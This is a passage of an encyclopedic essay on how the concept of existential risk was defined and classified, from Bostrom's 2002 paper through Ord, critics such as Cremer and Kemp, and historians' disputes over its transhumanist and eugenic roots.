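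| 2002 and 2013: permanent and drastic loss of potential | Unclear | No catastrophe, because the loss was not permanent | A catastrophe, but its date is unclear |
| 2015: loss of a large fraction of expected value | A catastrophe | A catastrophe, then a recovery | Two catastrophes |
| 2020: destruction of long-term potential | Depends on how one measures potential | The dystopia was recoverable | A catastrophe, but its date depends on the measure |

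On Bostrom's definitions, people living under the regime cannot know whether they have suffered an existential catastrophe, because that depends on what happens thousands of years later. If they escape, the takeover counts, like the ten-year Reich, as a disaster from which humanity recovers. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought it odd to withhold the label from an event we should try to prevent for exactly the same reasons as events that receive it. On their definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe because it destroys 95 percent of the expected value. They called an escape an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. The eruption is a second existential catastrophe because it destroys all the remaining value, though that is only 5 of the original 100 points.

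In his 2020 book, Ord deliberately left open how to measure humanity's potential. If potential is the value of the best future still available, a takeover that humanity could still escape does not destroy it. If potential also depends on how hard that future is to reach, a takeover that is hard to escape destroys most of it.

The 2015 definition is the most useful for someone deciding what to prevent, but it also has an odd result. Suppose the Cuban missile crisis raised the probability of human extinction to one half. Its outbreak might then count as an existential catastrophe, because it destroyed half the expected value of the future, and its end thirteen days later as a eucatastrophe, because it restored that value. Most people would say that humanity had a narrow escape, which fits Bostrom's definition because he requires the harm to be permanent.

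### The list of dangers

Bostrom surveyed the causes of existential risk one by one, and this became the standard way of presenting the subject. According to Beard and Torres, the main sections of *Global Catastrophic Risks* cover risks from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. Ord's book has chapters on natural, man-made and future risks. In 2024 the research organization RAND published an assessment for the US government that covers six dangers separately, including asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war.

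The order of the dangers changed much more. In 2008 the Oxford institute informally surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks, asking how likely various dangers were to cause human extinction before 2100. Their median answers appear below beside Bostrom's ranking and Ord's estimates. Ord's estimates cover the century after 2020 and include existential catastrophes other than extinction.

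| Danger | Rank in 2002 | Conference survey, 2008 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 1 for misuse, 6 for accidents | 5% for weapons, 0.5% for accidents | Part of a general 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 2 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Superintelligence | 4 | 5% | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered disease | 5 | 2% | 1 in 30 |
| Natural disease | 9 | 0.05% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 10 | Not included | 1 in 1,000,000 |
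| Climate change | 11, for runaway warming | Not included | 1 in 1,000 |

All three sources put the main man-made dangers far ahead of natural ones. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) takes its title from Ord's estimate for all dangers combined. He put the natural risk at only 1 in 10,000, so his total is about 1,700 times as large. In *The Precipice* he took some hope from this, since people can also reduce the dangers they create.

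Bostrom's 2002 list included asteroids but left out supervolcanoes, which he thought too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. Ord later gave supervolcanoes a probability of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times his figure for asteroids.

Nanotechnology, which Bostrom had ranked first, no longer had its own entry in Ord's table. Interest had faded, though no one had settled whether Drexler's machines are possible. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, wrote that the technology did not exist and might not be feasible. *Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, a review by the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, found that a few small non-profits worked on the subject and that it received little explicit attention in academia. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA* tentatively suggests that two or three people should be spending at least half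 their time on it within three years. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, complain that older, speculative papers still dominate the literature.

Superintelligence took its place. Bostrom gave superintelligence a paragraph in 2002 and a book in 2014. Ord puts the risk from artificial intelligence at 1 in 10, which is about 60 percent of his total. The reason was partly practical. Beard and Torres report that many effective altruists chose to work on controlling such machines because few others did and progress seemed possible, and not necessarily because they thought the machines were the most likely cause of disaster.

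Ord's figures are personal judgements, like the estimates of Leslie, Bostrom and Rees. *Critical Review of The Precipice* argues that neither engineered pandemics nor artificial intelligence is nearly as dangerous as Ord believes. If so, his claim that we live at a uniquely dangerous time fails, because those two risks account for most of his total.

### From posthumans to humanity

The word "posthuman" largely disappeared from the definitions, but nobody went back to defining existential risk as the end of *Homo sapiens*. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, a 2015 IEET essay, Torres explains why that definition would be awkward. If our descendants evolved over millions of years into a species better than us by any reasonable standard, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but it would be strange to call this a disaster. Torres calls this the "Problem of Good Extinction".

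Later writers avoided the problem by defining "humanity" more broadly. According to an FAQ from the Oxford institute, quoted on LessWrong's reference page, the word does not mean the biological species. If we merged with intelligent machines or they replaced us, that would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, though it might be if their lives were much worse than ours. *Are existential risks just about humanity* reports a similar definition from Ord, who used the word because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and who wanted it to include any new kinds of moral agents we might create.

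A reader can accept Ord's definition without being a transhumanist, and Beard and Torres note that effective altruism had no prior commitment to transhumanism. But part of the older transhumanist idea remains. In an endnote to his book, Ord wrote that if our potential greatly exceeds what civilization has achieved, then locking in its present state would be an existential catastrophe, for example by irrevocably giving up further technological progress. Joy's relinquishment would qualify if it covered all technology and were irreversible.

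### Maxipok and the value of the future

Bostrom repeated the maxipok rule in 2013, and LessWrong still quotes his earlier advice to utilitarians, "Minimize existential risk!" The rule sets a goal but gives no way to choose which danger to work on. To choose, effective altruists adopted a test from the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). They ask how important a problem is, how much progress is possible and how few people already work on it.

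The answer may not be the largest danger. Suppose a well-studied danger carries a 5 percent risk, and another $10 million would reduce it by one part in 100,000. A neglected danger carries a 1 percent risk, and the same money would reduce it by one part in 1,000:

well-studied danger: 5% ÷ 100,000 = 0.00005 percentage points

neglected danger: 1% ÷ 1,000 = 0.001 percentage points

The money does 20 times as much good in the neglected field. Someone who follows maxipok should agree, because the calculation shows how to get the largest increase in the chance of an okay outcome.

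Some effective altruists doubted that avoiding existential disaster was enough, because they worried about suffering risks, or s-risks, in which the future contains suffering on an astronomical scale. Beard and Torres suggest that Bostrom might have to call a stable, technologically mature future okay even if it contained more suffering than well-being. This is a little unfair to his 2002 paper, where he allowed that a posthuman world run by one selfish upload could be "worse than worthless", and classed it as a shriek.

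The very large future survived too, with even larger numbers. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that at least 10^54 years of conscious life were possible if computers could run human minds. He supposed that this estimate had only a 1 percent chance of being correct, and that someone could reduce existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point, or 10^−20:

10^54 × 0.01 × 10^−20 = 10^32 years of life

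Bostrom described the gain as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, which is 10^20 lives. At 100 years per life, his figures give 10^30, so he understated it by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't change his conclusion, and that should worry anyone who uses such calculations, because with stakes this large, almost any guess about a tiny probability will justify almost any project. Critics call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. In Olum's example, a stranger asks you for a dollar and promises something in return. You are nearly sure the promise is false, but if the promised reward is large enough, paying still seems to have the higher expected value.

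Matheny had already shown that the case for prevention did not need such numbers. He considered a $20 billion system for detecting and deflecting asteroids that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction this century. He assumed ten billion people and a future of 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* survived:

0.0000005 × 10 billion people × 1.6 million years = 8 billion years of life

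$20 billion ÷ 8 billion = $2.50 per year of life

If humanity would die out anyway after 1,000 years, the cost rises to $4,000 per year of life. Governments often pay more than that for medical treatment, so someone who expects humanity to last only that long could still support the system.

Ord relied less on the size of the future than Bostrom had in 2003. The abstract of his chapter *Existential Risk* lists several other reasons for concern, including the betrayal of our past, the virtues and vices of civilizations, and humanity's possible cosmic significance. Schell and Sagan had given reasons based on the past and on cosmic significance in the 1980s. Such reasons matter because people who reject total utilitarianism can accept them.

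### The doomsday argument loses its place

The doomsday argument had less influence on how later researchers estimated risk than any other idea in Leslie's book. Bostrom had already declined to apply it. Beard and Torres write that effective altruists treated probabilities as degrees of belief, which encouraged them to use evidence, even very limited evidence, rather than purely theoretical considerations such as the doomsday argument. Effective altruists assembled expert surveys, simple models and personal estimates that the author defended separately for each danger. The 2008 survey and Ord's table both came from this approach.

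Other anthropic ideas lasted better, and researchers kept debating how far humanity's survival shows that natural risks are low. Material on LessWrong still includes the claims that selection effects make the past a poor guide to existential risk and that a high level of such risk might be the Great Filter. Beard and Torres say that people in the field widely accept such arguments but outsiders are generally sceptical.

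### Weak systems instead of single causes

Some researchers came to think that the cause-by-cause survey was misleading. They argued that an eruption or a war kills people partly because of how those people live when it happens. With a list of causes, we tend to ask how large an eruption would have to be to end civilization, but the answer also depends on food stocks, trade and governments.

Beard and Torres treat this work as a third wave of the field and give many examples. Torres is an interested party, having contributed to the same movement by classifying the people who might destroy the world, deliberately or accidentally. In 2014 Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh combined existential risk with research on planetary boundaries, the limits within which the Earth's environment stays fairly stable. They wanted to know how much environmental change people could adapt to before their societies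 suffered an irreversible loss.

Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, scholars of law and policy in Copenhagen, borrowed the distinction between hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures from the study of disasters. For example, a supervolcano is a hazard, the failure of farming is a vulnerability, and the loss of sunlight that connects them is an exposure. A society with large food reserves is less vulnerable to the same eruption. They also argued that a small shock could start an existential catastrophe in a fragile enough society, and they called this a "boring apocalypse".

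Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge, including Rees, asked which critical system would fail in any possible catastrophe, how the failure would spread around the world, and why people would not stop it. A regional famine threatens the food system but may not spread. A volcanic winter and a nuclear winter have different causes, but both spread through the atmosphere and destroy harvests. Preparing to grow food without sunlight would therefore protect people against both.

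This approach did not belong only to critics of the Oxford institute. Three researchers with ties to it, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divided the path to extinction into three stages. A disaster has to start, become global and then reach everyone. If the chances of these are 20 percent, 10 percent and 1 percent, each given the stage before, then:

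0.20 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 0.02 percent

Halving any one of the three numbers halves the risk of extinction. Better shelters could therefore reduce the risk as much as preventing half the wars or outbreaks that might lead to extinction, and they would also help against unforeseen dangers. Bostrom also considered responses in his 2002 paper, but he organized it by cause and outcome.

The philosopher Karin Kuhlemann made a more radical criticism. She argued that researchers preferred "sexy" risks, such as asteroids and artificial intelligence, which strike suddenly and fit into one discipline, and neglected "unsexy" ones that build up slowly, such as soil erosion, scarcity of fresh water and overpopulation. She thought an existential catastrophe would be bad because it would harm living people, so she saw much less difference between a disaster that killed everyone and one that killed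 billions.

Soil erosion could cause terrible famines, but it is harder to see how it would kill everyone or permanently prevent recovery. Whether it deserves as much attention as an engineered virus depends on whether the absence of future people is a further loss, a question on which Parfit and Narveson disagreed. Researchers can learn how a famine might spread by studying systems, but they cannot settle that question this way.

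### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, made the best-known challenge from within the field in their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*. They attacked what they called the "techno-utopian approach", a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. They argued that it does not represent the values of most people, though its supporters often claim to speak for humanity. They also thought it served elites who were contributing to existential risk.

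Cremer and Kemp objected to defining existential risk by a loss of value, because this ties research to one group's idea of what is valuable. They wanted to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. They also criticized researchers for assuming that nobody can stop technology, studying threats one at a time with simple models, and relying on expected value when the probabilities are deeply uncertain.

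The complaint about threats is largely fair to the 2002 paper, but by 2021 it was less fair to the field, given the work on systems and layered defences. On technology, a defender of Bostrom can point out that his later "technological completion conjecture" is conditional. It states that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. Beard and Torres doubt that even this shows that a dangerous machine is inevitable. They note that humanity has so far avoided collective suicide and ask why it could not also stop research on superintelligence.

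The proposal about definitions is more difficult. Scientists can estimate how much smoke a war would produce without deciding whether extinction is worse than 99 percent of people dying. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already partly anticipated the proposal by recommending the plainer term "extinction risk" wherever it was adequate. But Bostrom's supporters can reply that someone has to choose which outcomes to study. A comfortable permanent tyranny kills nobody, so it would be included only if we judge that its subjects have lost something important. Excluding it by counting only deaths is also a value judgment.

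This reply shows that researchers cannot avoid values altogether, but not that they should use Bostrom's. A citizens' assembly could discuss which futures would be unacceptable, and people who disagreed about posthumans might still agree to oppose a permanent tyranny. The democratic process would have its own difficulties, since future generations cannot vote and present voters may prefer to spend money on themselves.

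Cremer and Kemp's worry about elites also applies to research funding. Beard and Torres suggest that people may have withheld criticism for fear of losing donors. Effective altruists funded so much of the field that a young researcher would have had good reason to be careful.

### How people use the term now

People who study humanity's long-term prospects still use the 2002 meaning. LessWrong quotes Bostrom's original definition in full, and its first examples are human extinction and "permanent global totalitarianism". MacAskill and Assadi's 2026 criticism of maxipok also concerns the concept in this broad sense. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could slowly lose control of their economies, cultures and governments as machines replace people. They call the permanent disempowerment of humanity an existential catastrophe, one that need not begin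 with a sudden attack. Their paper combines Bostrom's concern about irreversible loss with the later interest in fragile systems.

Others use the term more loosely. Beard and Bronson, in a 2023 introduction to the field, write mainly about human extinction and the collapse of civilization. The philosopher Adrian Currie has defined an existential risk as a threat to the existence of a particular thing, such as a species or a culture. By his definition, the destruction of one people could be an existential risk to that people. This would partly answer the objection in *Endgame Philosophy* that Bostrom excluded genocide.

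Many researchers prefer the term "global catastrophic risk", which covers disasters that humanity would survive. One common threshold is the death of about 10 percent of the world's population, now about 800 million people, or comparable damage. Such a disaster is easier to define than a loss of potential, and governments can take it seriously without a theory of the distant future.

Legislators have mostly chosen narrower language. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which the US Congress passed in December 2022, defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. That definition excludes a permanent world tyranny that killed nobody, though such a tyranny was one of Bostrom's main examples. California's law on advanced artificial intelligence, which the governor signed in September 2025, instead regulates "catastrophic risk", with a threshold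 of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

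## How historians explain the concept's origin, and whether the origin matters

Historians disagree about the concept's origin partly because they define existential risk differently. The idea of human extinction can be traced back at least two centuries, but very few people before Bostrom discussed the full range of outcomes in his 2002 definition, which includes a comfortable tyranny that never ends. Historians also disagree about why people began to worry when they did, and whether the part transhumanists played is a reason to distrust the concept.

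### Moynihan's long discovery

Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, argues in *X-Risk* (2020) that people first began to discover during the Enlightenment that humanity could die out for good. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, a podcast interview with a written summary of the book, describes the earlier view as a belief that nothing could destroy value. Aristotle supposed that people had probably perfected and lost each art and science infinitely many times. Kant wrote that he would bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets had inhabitants. If people lived on countless other worlds, or always returned, the end of humanity on Earth would be no great loss.

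Moynihan does not count religious prophecies about the end of the world as early versions of the idea. In prophecies of the Day of Judgement, God ends history for a reason and souls live on elsewhere, whereas after human extinction the universe would carry on with nobody left to find a reason for anything.

Moynihan (2020), in *Existential risk and human extinction*, traces the concept to geology, demography and probability theory. Naturalists first thought fossils were stones that happened to look like animals. In the seventeenth century John Ray recognized that some fossils matched no known species, but he thought the animals must still live somewhere unexplored. Later naturalists accepted that species die out, which meant that humans could too. Demographers treated humanity as one population whose numbers might fall. Probability theory, especially Thomas Bayes's essay of 1763, let people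 estimate the probability of an event that had never happened. By the 1770s people were calculating the odds that a comet would hit the Earth.

Novelists and poets soon took up the subject. In 1805 the French writer Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville imagined humanity dwindling through infertility. In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), everyone but the narrator dies, most of them from a plague. According to Beard and Torres, the poet Byron wondered aloud whether people would one day use steam to hurl mountains at an approaching comet.

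This history shows that much of the concept is older than transhumanism. It explains Bostrom's article less well, since geology, demography and probability had been available for two centuries by then. Historians also risk reading later ideas into earlier authors. Hear This Idea describes Sidgwick as concluding that failing to prevent extinction would be the greatest conceivable crime, but he was writing about a universal decision not to have children. Moynihan, who worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, is open about wanting to counter what he calls "suspicious" history, which uses an idea's past to discredit what people believe now.

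### Torres's existential moods

In *Human Extinction*, Torres (2024) organizes the history by "existential moods", meaning what most educated Westerners of a period believe about whether, how and how soon humanity could die out. The mood changes when scientists find a credible new way for everyone to die, provided that people no longer believe on religious grounds that human extinction is impossible.

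In Torres's account, nearly everyone took humanity's survival for granted until the mid-nineteenth century. Physicists then formulated the second law of thermodynamics, which implied that the Sun would eventually burn out. Extinction now seemed certain but very distant. Beard and Torres quote the American geologist Alexander Winchell, who in 1870 looked ahead to when the last man would "gaze upon the frozen Earth". After the Second World War, nuclear weapons made extinction possible at any moment.

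Another change began in 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. Until then most scientists had doubted that global catastrophes happened, and had explained apparent mass extinctions as gaps in the fossil record. The recognition of an impact crater in Mexico in 1990 persuaded them that nature could kill almost everything quite suddenly. The latest mood, which dates from around 2000, is a suspicion that new technologies and environmental damage will make this century more dangerous than the last.

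Torres and Moynihan disagree more about which events count than about what happened. Moynihan wants to know when the thought of human extinction became possible, so Shelley's novel matters to him because it shows that a writer could imagine the last human being by 1826. Torres asks whether people expected extinction, and the novel doesn't show that Shelley's contemporaries did. Torres better explains why concern rose sharply in the 1950s and again around 2000. But Torres's claims about moods are claims about what large numbers of people believed, and scientists and novelists are a small and unusual sample. A dated collection of sermons, newspapers and private letters would test those claims better.

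Bostrom had suggested a simpler explanation in his 2002 article. He thought there had probably been no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from very rare asteroid or comet impacts, so earlier generations had little to worry about. This explains the timing of the nuclear fears, but not Byron's speculation about a comet or why geologists resisted the idea of sudden mass extinctions for so long.

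### Waves and political visions

Beard and Torres divide existential risk studies into waves, borrowing from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who used the word "paradigm" for a shared set of concepts and practices. They distinguish the waves by how researchers define their terms, what they value, how they classify risks and which methods they use. The first wave began with Bostrom's article and was explicitly transhumanist. Effective altruists led the second, and the third studies fragile systems more than single causes. Beard and Torres don't claim that each wave was a separate group of people or that a new one replaced the last.

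Beard and Torres attribute two motives to the first wave, transhumanism and total utilitarianism. Bostrom's 2002 article is plainly transhumanist, but it gives future generations only one sentence. The evidence for utilitarianism comes mainly from "Astronomical Waste", published the following year, so the description fits Bostrom's work of the period better than the 2002 article alone. Beard and Torres also write that early researchers largely kept the methods of the worried scientists before them, who picked a cause, such as nuclear war, and traced the steps from it to disaster. Their account therefore implies that the break in 2002 was more about values than methods.

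Bell and Taillandier treat transhumanism as political thought and describe how its politics changed. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal were socialists who expected science to help abolish capitalism. In 1929 Bernal imagined people spending their first 60 to 120 years on "dancing, poetry and lovemaking" before exchanging their bodies for machinery. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a liberal who put his faith in international institutions. By the 1970s the Iranian-American futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, expected computer networks to make governments obsolete. Over the century the movement's centre shifted from Britain to the United States and from socialism to liberalism, and transhumanists came to place their main hopes in computers as well as biology.

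Bell and Taillandier end this history with Bostrom, whom they present as a liberal who wanted states and companies to coordinate. They think the argument for reducing existential risk "recast familiar tropes of human annihilation through science" in a new language of trial and error and evolved habits. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, distinguishes three liberal ideas of how a posthuman future might come about: through individuals with unlimited freedom to remake themselves, through the market, or through adding up everyone's interests over the long term. The last is closest to Bostrom's. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* traces how transhumanist visions shifted from utopias to warnings of catastrophe.

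These studies help explain why Bostrom favored treaties while More preferred markets. They can't show that transhumanists were the first to worry about existential risk, because they begin with transhumanists. A historian who began with Schell or Leslie would trace a different history leading to Bostrom.

### Whether 2002 was a break or a new name

The earliest candidate for a general theory of such dangers is *Manhood of Humanity* (1921) by Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who had been wounded in the First World War. He thought human beings differed from animals because each generation can build on what earlier ones knew. But scientific knowledge multiplies, while law and government improve by small additions. Suppose both start at 1, science doubles in every generation and institutions gain one unit:

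science after six generations: 2^6 = 64

institutions after six generations: 1 + 6 = 7

Korzybski believed that strain between technology and social institutions builds up until war or revolution forces the institutions to adjust. He wanted to apply engineering methods to social life so that institutions could keep pace peacefully. Joy's worry about technology outrunning our ability to control it resembles this general diagnosis. But Korzybski was explaining wars and revolutions, and he did not survey the ways humanity might die out or distinguish the losses from which it could never recover.

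Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) surveys possible catastrophes in five classes. The last is a collapse of civilization in which people survive, but in primitive conditions that might continue indefinitely. This is close to one of Bostrom's crunches, so Asimov put extinction and lasting collapse on the same list before Bostrom did.

| Work | Causes considered | Losses without extinction | Why losing the future is bad |
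|---|---|---|---|
| Korzybski, 1921 | Institutions falling behind science | War and revolution, not necessarily permanent | Not a main subject |
| Asimov, 1979 | Many, from cosmic to human | Lasting collapse of civilization | Not a main subject |
| Leslie, 1996 | Many | Not a main subject | A chapter on ethics |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Many | Collapse, permanent tyranny, bad posthuman futures | One sentence and a reference to Leslie |

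Bostrom wrote that it was "surprising how little systematic work has been done in this area". This is a little ungenerous to Asimov and Leslie if the area is extinction, but fair if it includes every permanent and drastic loss of potential. None of the three earlier books defines a kind of disaster that includes both a virus that kills everyone and a world government that ends all progress, or gives a rule like maxipok for acting on such a definition. Bostrom mostly added a new name and a better classification to the existing work on extinction, but he also introduced a new category for catastrophes that people survive.

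Later usage supports this division. Philosophers who cite Bostrom usually adopt his wider definition and argue about its details. The US Congress adopted the term in 2022 but defined it as extinction, a definition Leslie could have given without transhumanist ideas. A systematic study of citations could show how common each practice is. If most authors who cite the 2002 article discuss only extinction, its main influence was to supply the name.

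Dated uses of the term could settle who coined it. Bostrom spoke on the subject in April 2001, and his own copy of the article dates its first version to 2001, so anyone crediting someone else needs an earlier example with the same meaning. Searching for "existential" alone would be misleading because the word has been used in other senses. In 1983 McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, wrote about "existential deterrence", meaning that nuclear weapons deter simply because they exist. Bostrom didn't explain the adjective in 2002. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, another chapter of *Calamity Theory*, criticizes the whole field for not discussing what the word means or how it relates to existentialism, the philosophy of how people live with freedom and mortality.

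Drafts might show whether transhumanism was part of the concept from the beginning. If an early draft covered only extinction and Bostrom added the failure to become posthuman later, the transhumanist part would look like an extension. The surviving evidence suggests it was there early, since his 2001 announcement already mentioned the destruction of humanity's potential. But mailing-list archives show that transhumanists had also encountered a philosopher's survey of extinction more than four years before Bostrom's talk, when Hanson recommended Leslie's book to the Extropians in 1996.

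### The charge of rebranding

Some critics think that concern about existential risk made transhumanism respectable. *Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman 2023), a working paper by a doctoral student at Antwerp, calls the effective altruism movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". Gleiberman argues that in the late 1990s the Extropians' libertarianism and extreme optimism embarrassed transhumanists who wanted academics and officials to take them seriously. In 2002 James Hughes, a leading member of the transhumanists' association, advised them to drop their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make transhumanist technologies safe and available to all.

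In Gleiberman's account, transhumanists then presented their programme as humanitarian. They could promise that superintelligence or a cure for ageing would save more lives than ordinary charity, or warn of catastrophe and offer to prevent it. Gleiberman calls the second tactic inoculation, which means admitting a project's faults early so that later attacks do less damage. The aims stayed the same, including space settlement, superintelligent machines, human enhancement and digital minds.

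The paper is right about the continuity of aims. Bostrom never hid it, and his definition counted a permanent failure to become posthuman as a disaster. He also wanted academic respectability, as he told a mailing list when he announced the association in 1998. But the dates don't fit the idea that the warnings began as a response to Hughes's advice. The association's draft principles mentioned extinction in 1998, and Bostrom was speaking about existential risk in April 2001. He also published the article in a journal originally called the *Journal of Transhumanism*, which would have been a poor way to disguise transhumanist aims.

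A charge of inoculation is hard to test from published work, because a sincere person and a clever publicist might both begin by admitting the dangers. Private letters or planning documents would be better evidence. Bostrom's policy proposals are a partial test. He proposed worldwide surveillance of nanotechnology and the use of force against countries that developed it recklessly, and someone who only wanted to promote the technology would have little reason to propose either. Gleiberman could correctly reply that Bostrom still expected people to build it eventually.

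### Eugenics and the fear of extinction

A more serious charge concerns eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. In *Elites Against Extinction*, a review of Moynihan's book for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Harper (2021) objects that the book never uses the word "eugenics". The book describes Haldane's eugenics as a "daring task of redirecting our own evolution" and discusses his idea of growing embryos outside the womb without mentioning that he meant it as a eugenic tool.

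Harper supplies some of the missing history. Once Darwin had made extinction look ordinary and gradual, people could hope to foresee and prevent it, and some looked to eugenics to do so. In 1909 the physician Caleb Saleeby announced that "eugenics is going to save the world". Haldane's *Daedalus* (1923) described a future in which artificial wombs had saved civilization from the fertility of its "less desirable members". In 1928 the doctor Charles Bond compared poor people he considered biologically feeble to cancer cells. Julian Huxley warned in 1936 that without eugenics "Humanity will gradually destroy itself".

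Harper does not think that today's researchers are villains, and calls it "rather hyperbolic" of Torres to claim that Bostrom's philosophy contains the ingredients of a genocide. Harper also acknowledges that Haldane opposed imperialism and that Huxley spoke out against the Nazis. Bell and Taillandier add that Haldane criticized mainstream eugenicists for using bad biology to justify inequalities of race and class, though he still wanted to prevent the births of people he called the "inevitably inefficient one per cent".

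The omission is a fault in Moynihan's book, because these writers thought about human survival and eugenics together. How much the connection explains is less clear. Eugenics was popular with British intellectuals of many kinds. If half of all prominent scientific writers in the 1920s supported it, we would expect about half of those who wrote about extinction to support it too, even if the two interests had no special link. Harper chose examples of people who feared for humanity and supported eugenics. A fair test would compare them with contemporaries who feared for humanity but rejected eugenics, and with eugenicists who had no interest in extinction.

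Harper is also less reliable on the 1990s. In a 1999 article in *Mind*, Bostrom answered one pair of critics of the doomsday argument, but he went on to judge the argument inconclusive. The review misreports Bostrom as finding it reasonable to predict the end of humanity by probabilistic arguments.

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru extended the charge to the present in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). The acronym stands for overlapping movements that include transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism. The paper argues that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics, share its habit of ranking people by intelligence, and now drive the race to build machines with general intelligence. Transhumanism has a direct link to eugenics through Huxley. Existential risk has a more distant one, since many who worried about extinction between Huxley and Bostrom,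 including Schell and Sagan, were not trying to improve the human stock.

The best textual evidence for a connection is Bostrom's entry on "dysgenic" pressures among the crunches. He suggested that an advanced society might depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and that in some places these people seemed to have fewer children than others did. Haldane had expressed much the same fear in 1923. Bostrom put "dysgenic" in quotation marks and largely dismissed the danger, partly because he thought parents would probably soon be able to choose their children's genes.

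Despite Bostrom's dismissal, the entry still rests on the assumptions that civilization depends on the kind of intelligence IQ tests measure and that the wrong people might be having children. His remedy, parental choice, is very different from compulsory sterilization, but some people would still call it eugenics. The entry could easily be deleted, since his treatment of nuclear war, engineered viruses and superintelligence does not rely on it.

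### The 1996 e-mail

Bostrom's own early messages made the dispute more personal. In 1996, as a student in London, he joined an Extropian discussion about offensive ways of communicating and used as his example a sentence that called Black people more stupid than white people. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell quotes him as writing that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He added that most people would take it as an expression of hatred, and he used a racial slur to spell out what they would think it meant.

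In January 2023 Bostrom heard that somebody was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material, so he published the message himself. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called the message "disgusting" and said that it did not represent his views "then or now". He said he had apologized at the time, within 24 hours. He described unequal access to education, nutrition and health care as deeply unfair, and said that it sometimes led to differences in cognitive capacity. He left the question of whether genes also contribute to differences between groups to people with more relevant knowledge. He said he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured wide parental choice about genetic screening, including for some enhancements.

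The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email* brought the email to a wider public. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* connected it with longtermism and mentioned the criticism of Bostrom's entry on dysgenic pressures. Effective altruists disagreed about the apology. *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, a post on their online forum, called it "defensively couched", while one commenter replied that Bostrom had no duty to lie about how he saw ambiguous evidence. Other readers thought an apology for a racist email was a bad place to discuss eugenics. Bostrom had rejected the email as a whole but never said outright that its claim was false.

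Oxford University investigated and reported its conclusion in August 2023. In the part Bostrom has published, the university told him, "we do not consider you to be a racist," and said it considered his apology sincere.

The lines that newspapers quoted are not about extinction. They are a good reason to be wary of what Bostrom wrote about intelligence and heredity in those years, including the dysgenic entry, but they have no bearing on how likely a nuclear war is to kill everyone. It would be more useful to learn from the archives whether he or other Extropians connected race or heredity with human survival between 1996 and 2001. A historian would have to read the discussions of extinction in full to find out, because a search for only the most offensive messages would find them whether or not they influenced the concept.

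### When an origin is a reason for doubt

Rejecting a claim only because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. If a eugenicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth, we still need to deflect it. Beard and Torres, who criticize the first wave, say that its unpopular values do "not necessarily" undermine the truth of its claims. They object instead that those values led researchers to concentrate on a few technologies and made it harder for them to work with others.

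An idea's origin matters more when we have to trust someone's judgement. Bostrom described his estimate of at least 25 percent as a subjective opinion, so it is reasonable to ask who his associates were. For example, his ranking of bangs put the misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war, in an article he had presented to an institute founded to prepare the world for nanotechnology. Nobody has built the machines he feared, and by 2020 they had no entry of their own in Ord's table. The people around Bostrom may well have made the danger seem closer than it was. One could suspect the same of superintelligence, but the evidence for that danger no longer comes only from transhumanists.

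An origin also matters if the concept contains values that its users haven't noticed. Anyone who accepts the 2002 definition and Bostrom's idea of potential has agreed that a permanently human future would be a disaster. Critics can drop that judgment, and Cremer and Kemp went further and proposed studying extinction separately from its ethics. But critics can still keep the concern about extinction, because many people reached it without any interest in posthumans. Schell appealed to a common world, Parfit to the unfinished history of civilization and Jonas to moral responsibility. Rees and Posner worried mainly about what might happen to ordinary people. In 2007 Matheny defended spending on protection from asteroids by assuming that humanity would last about as long as *Homo erectus*.

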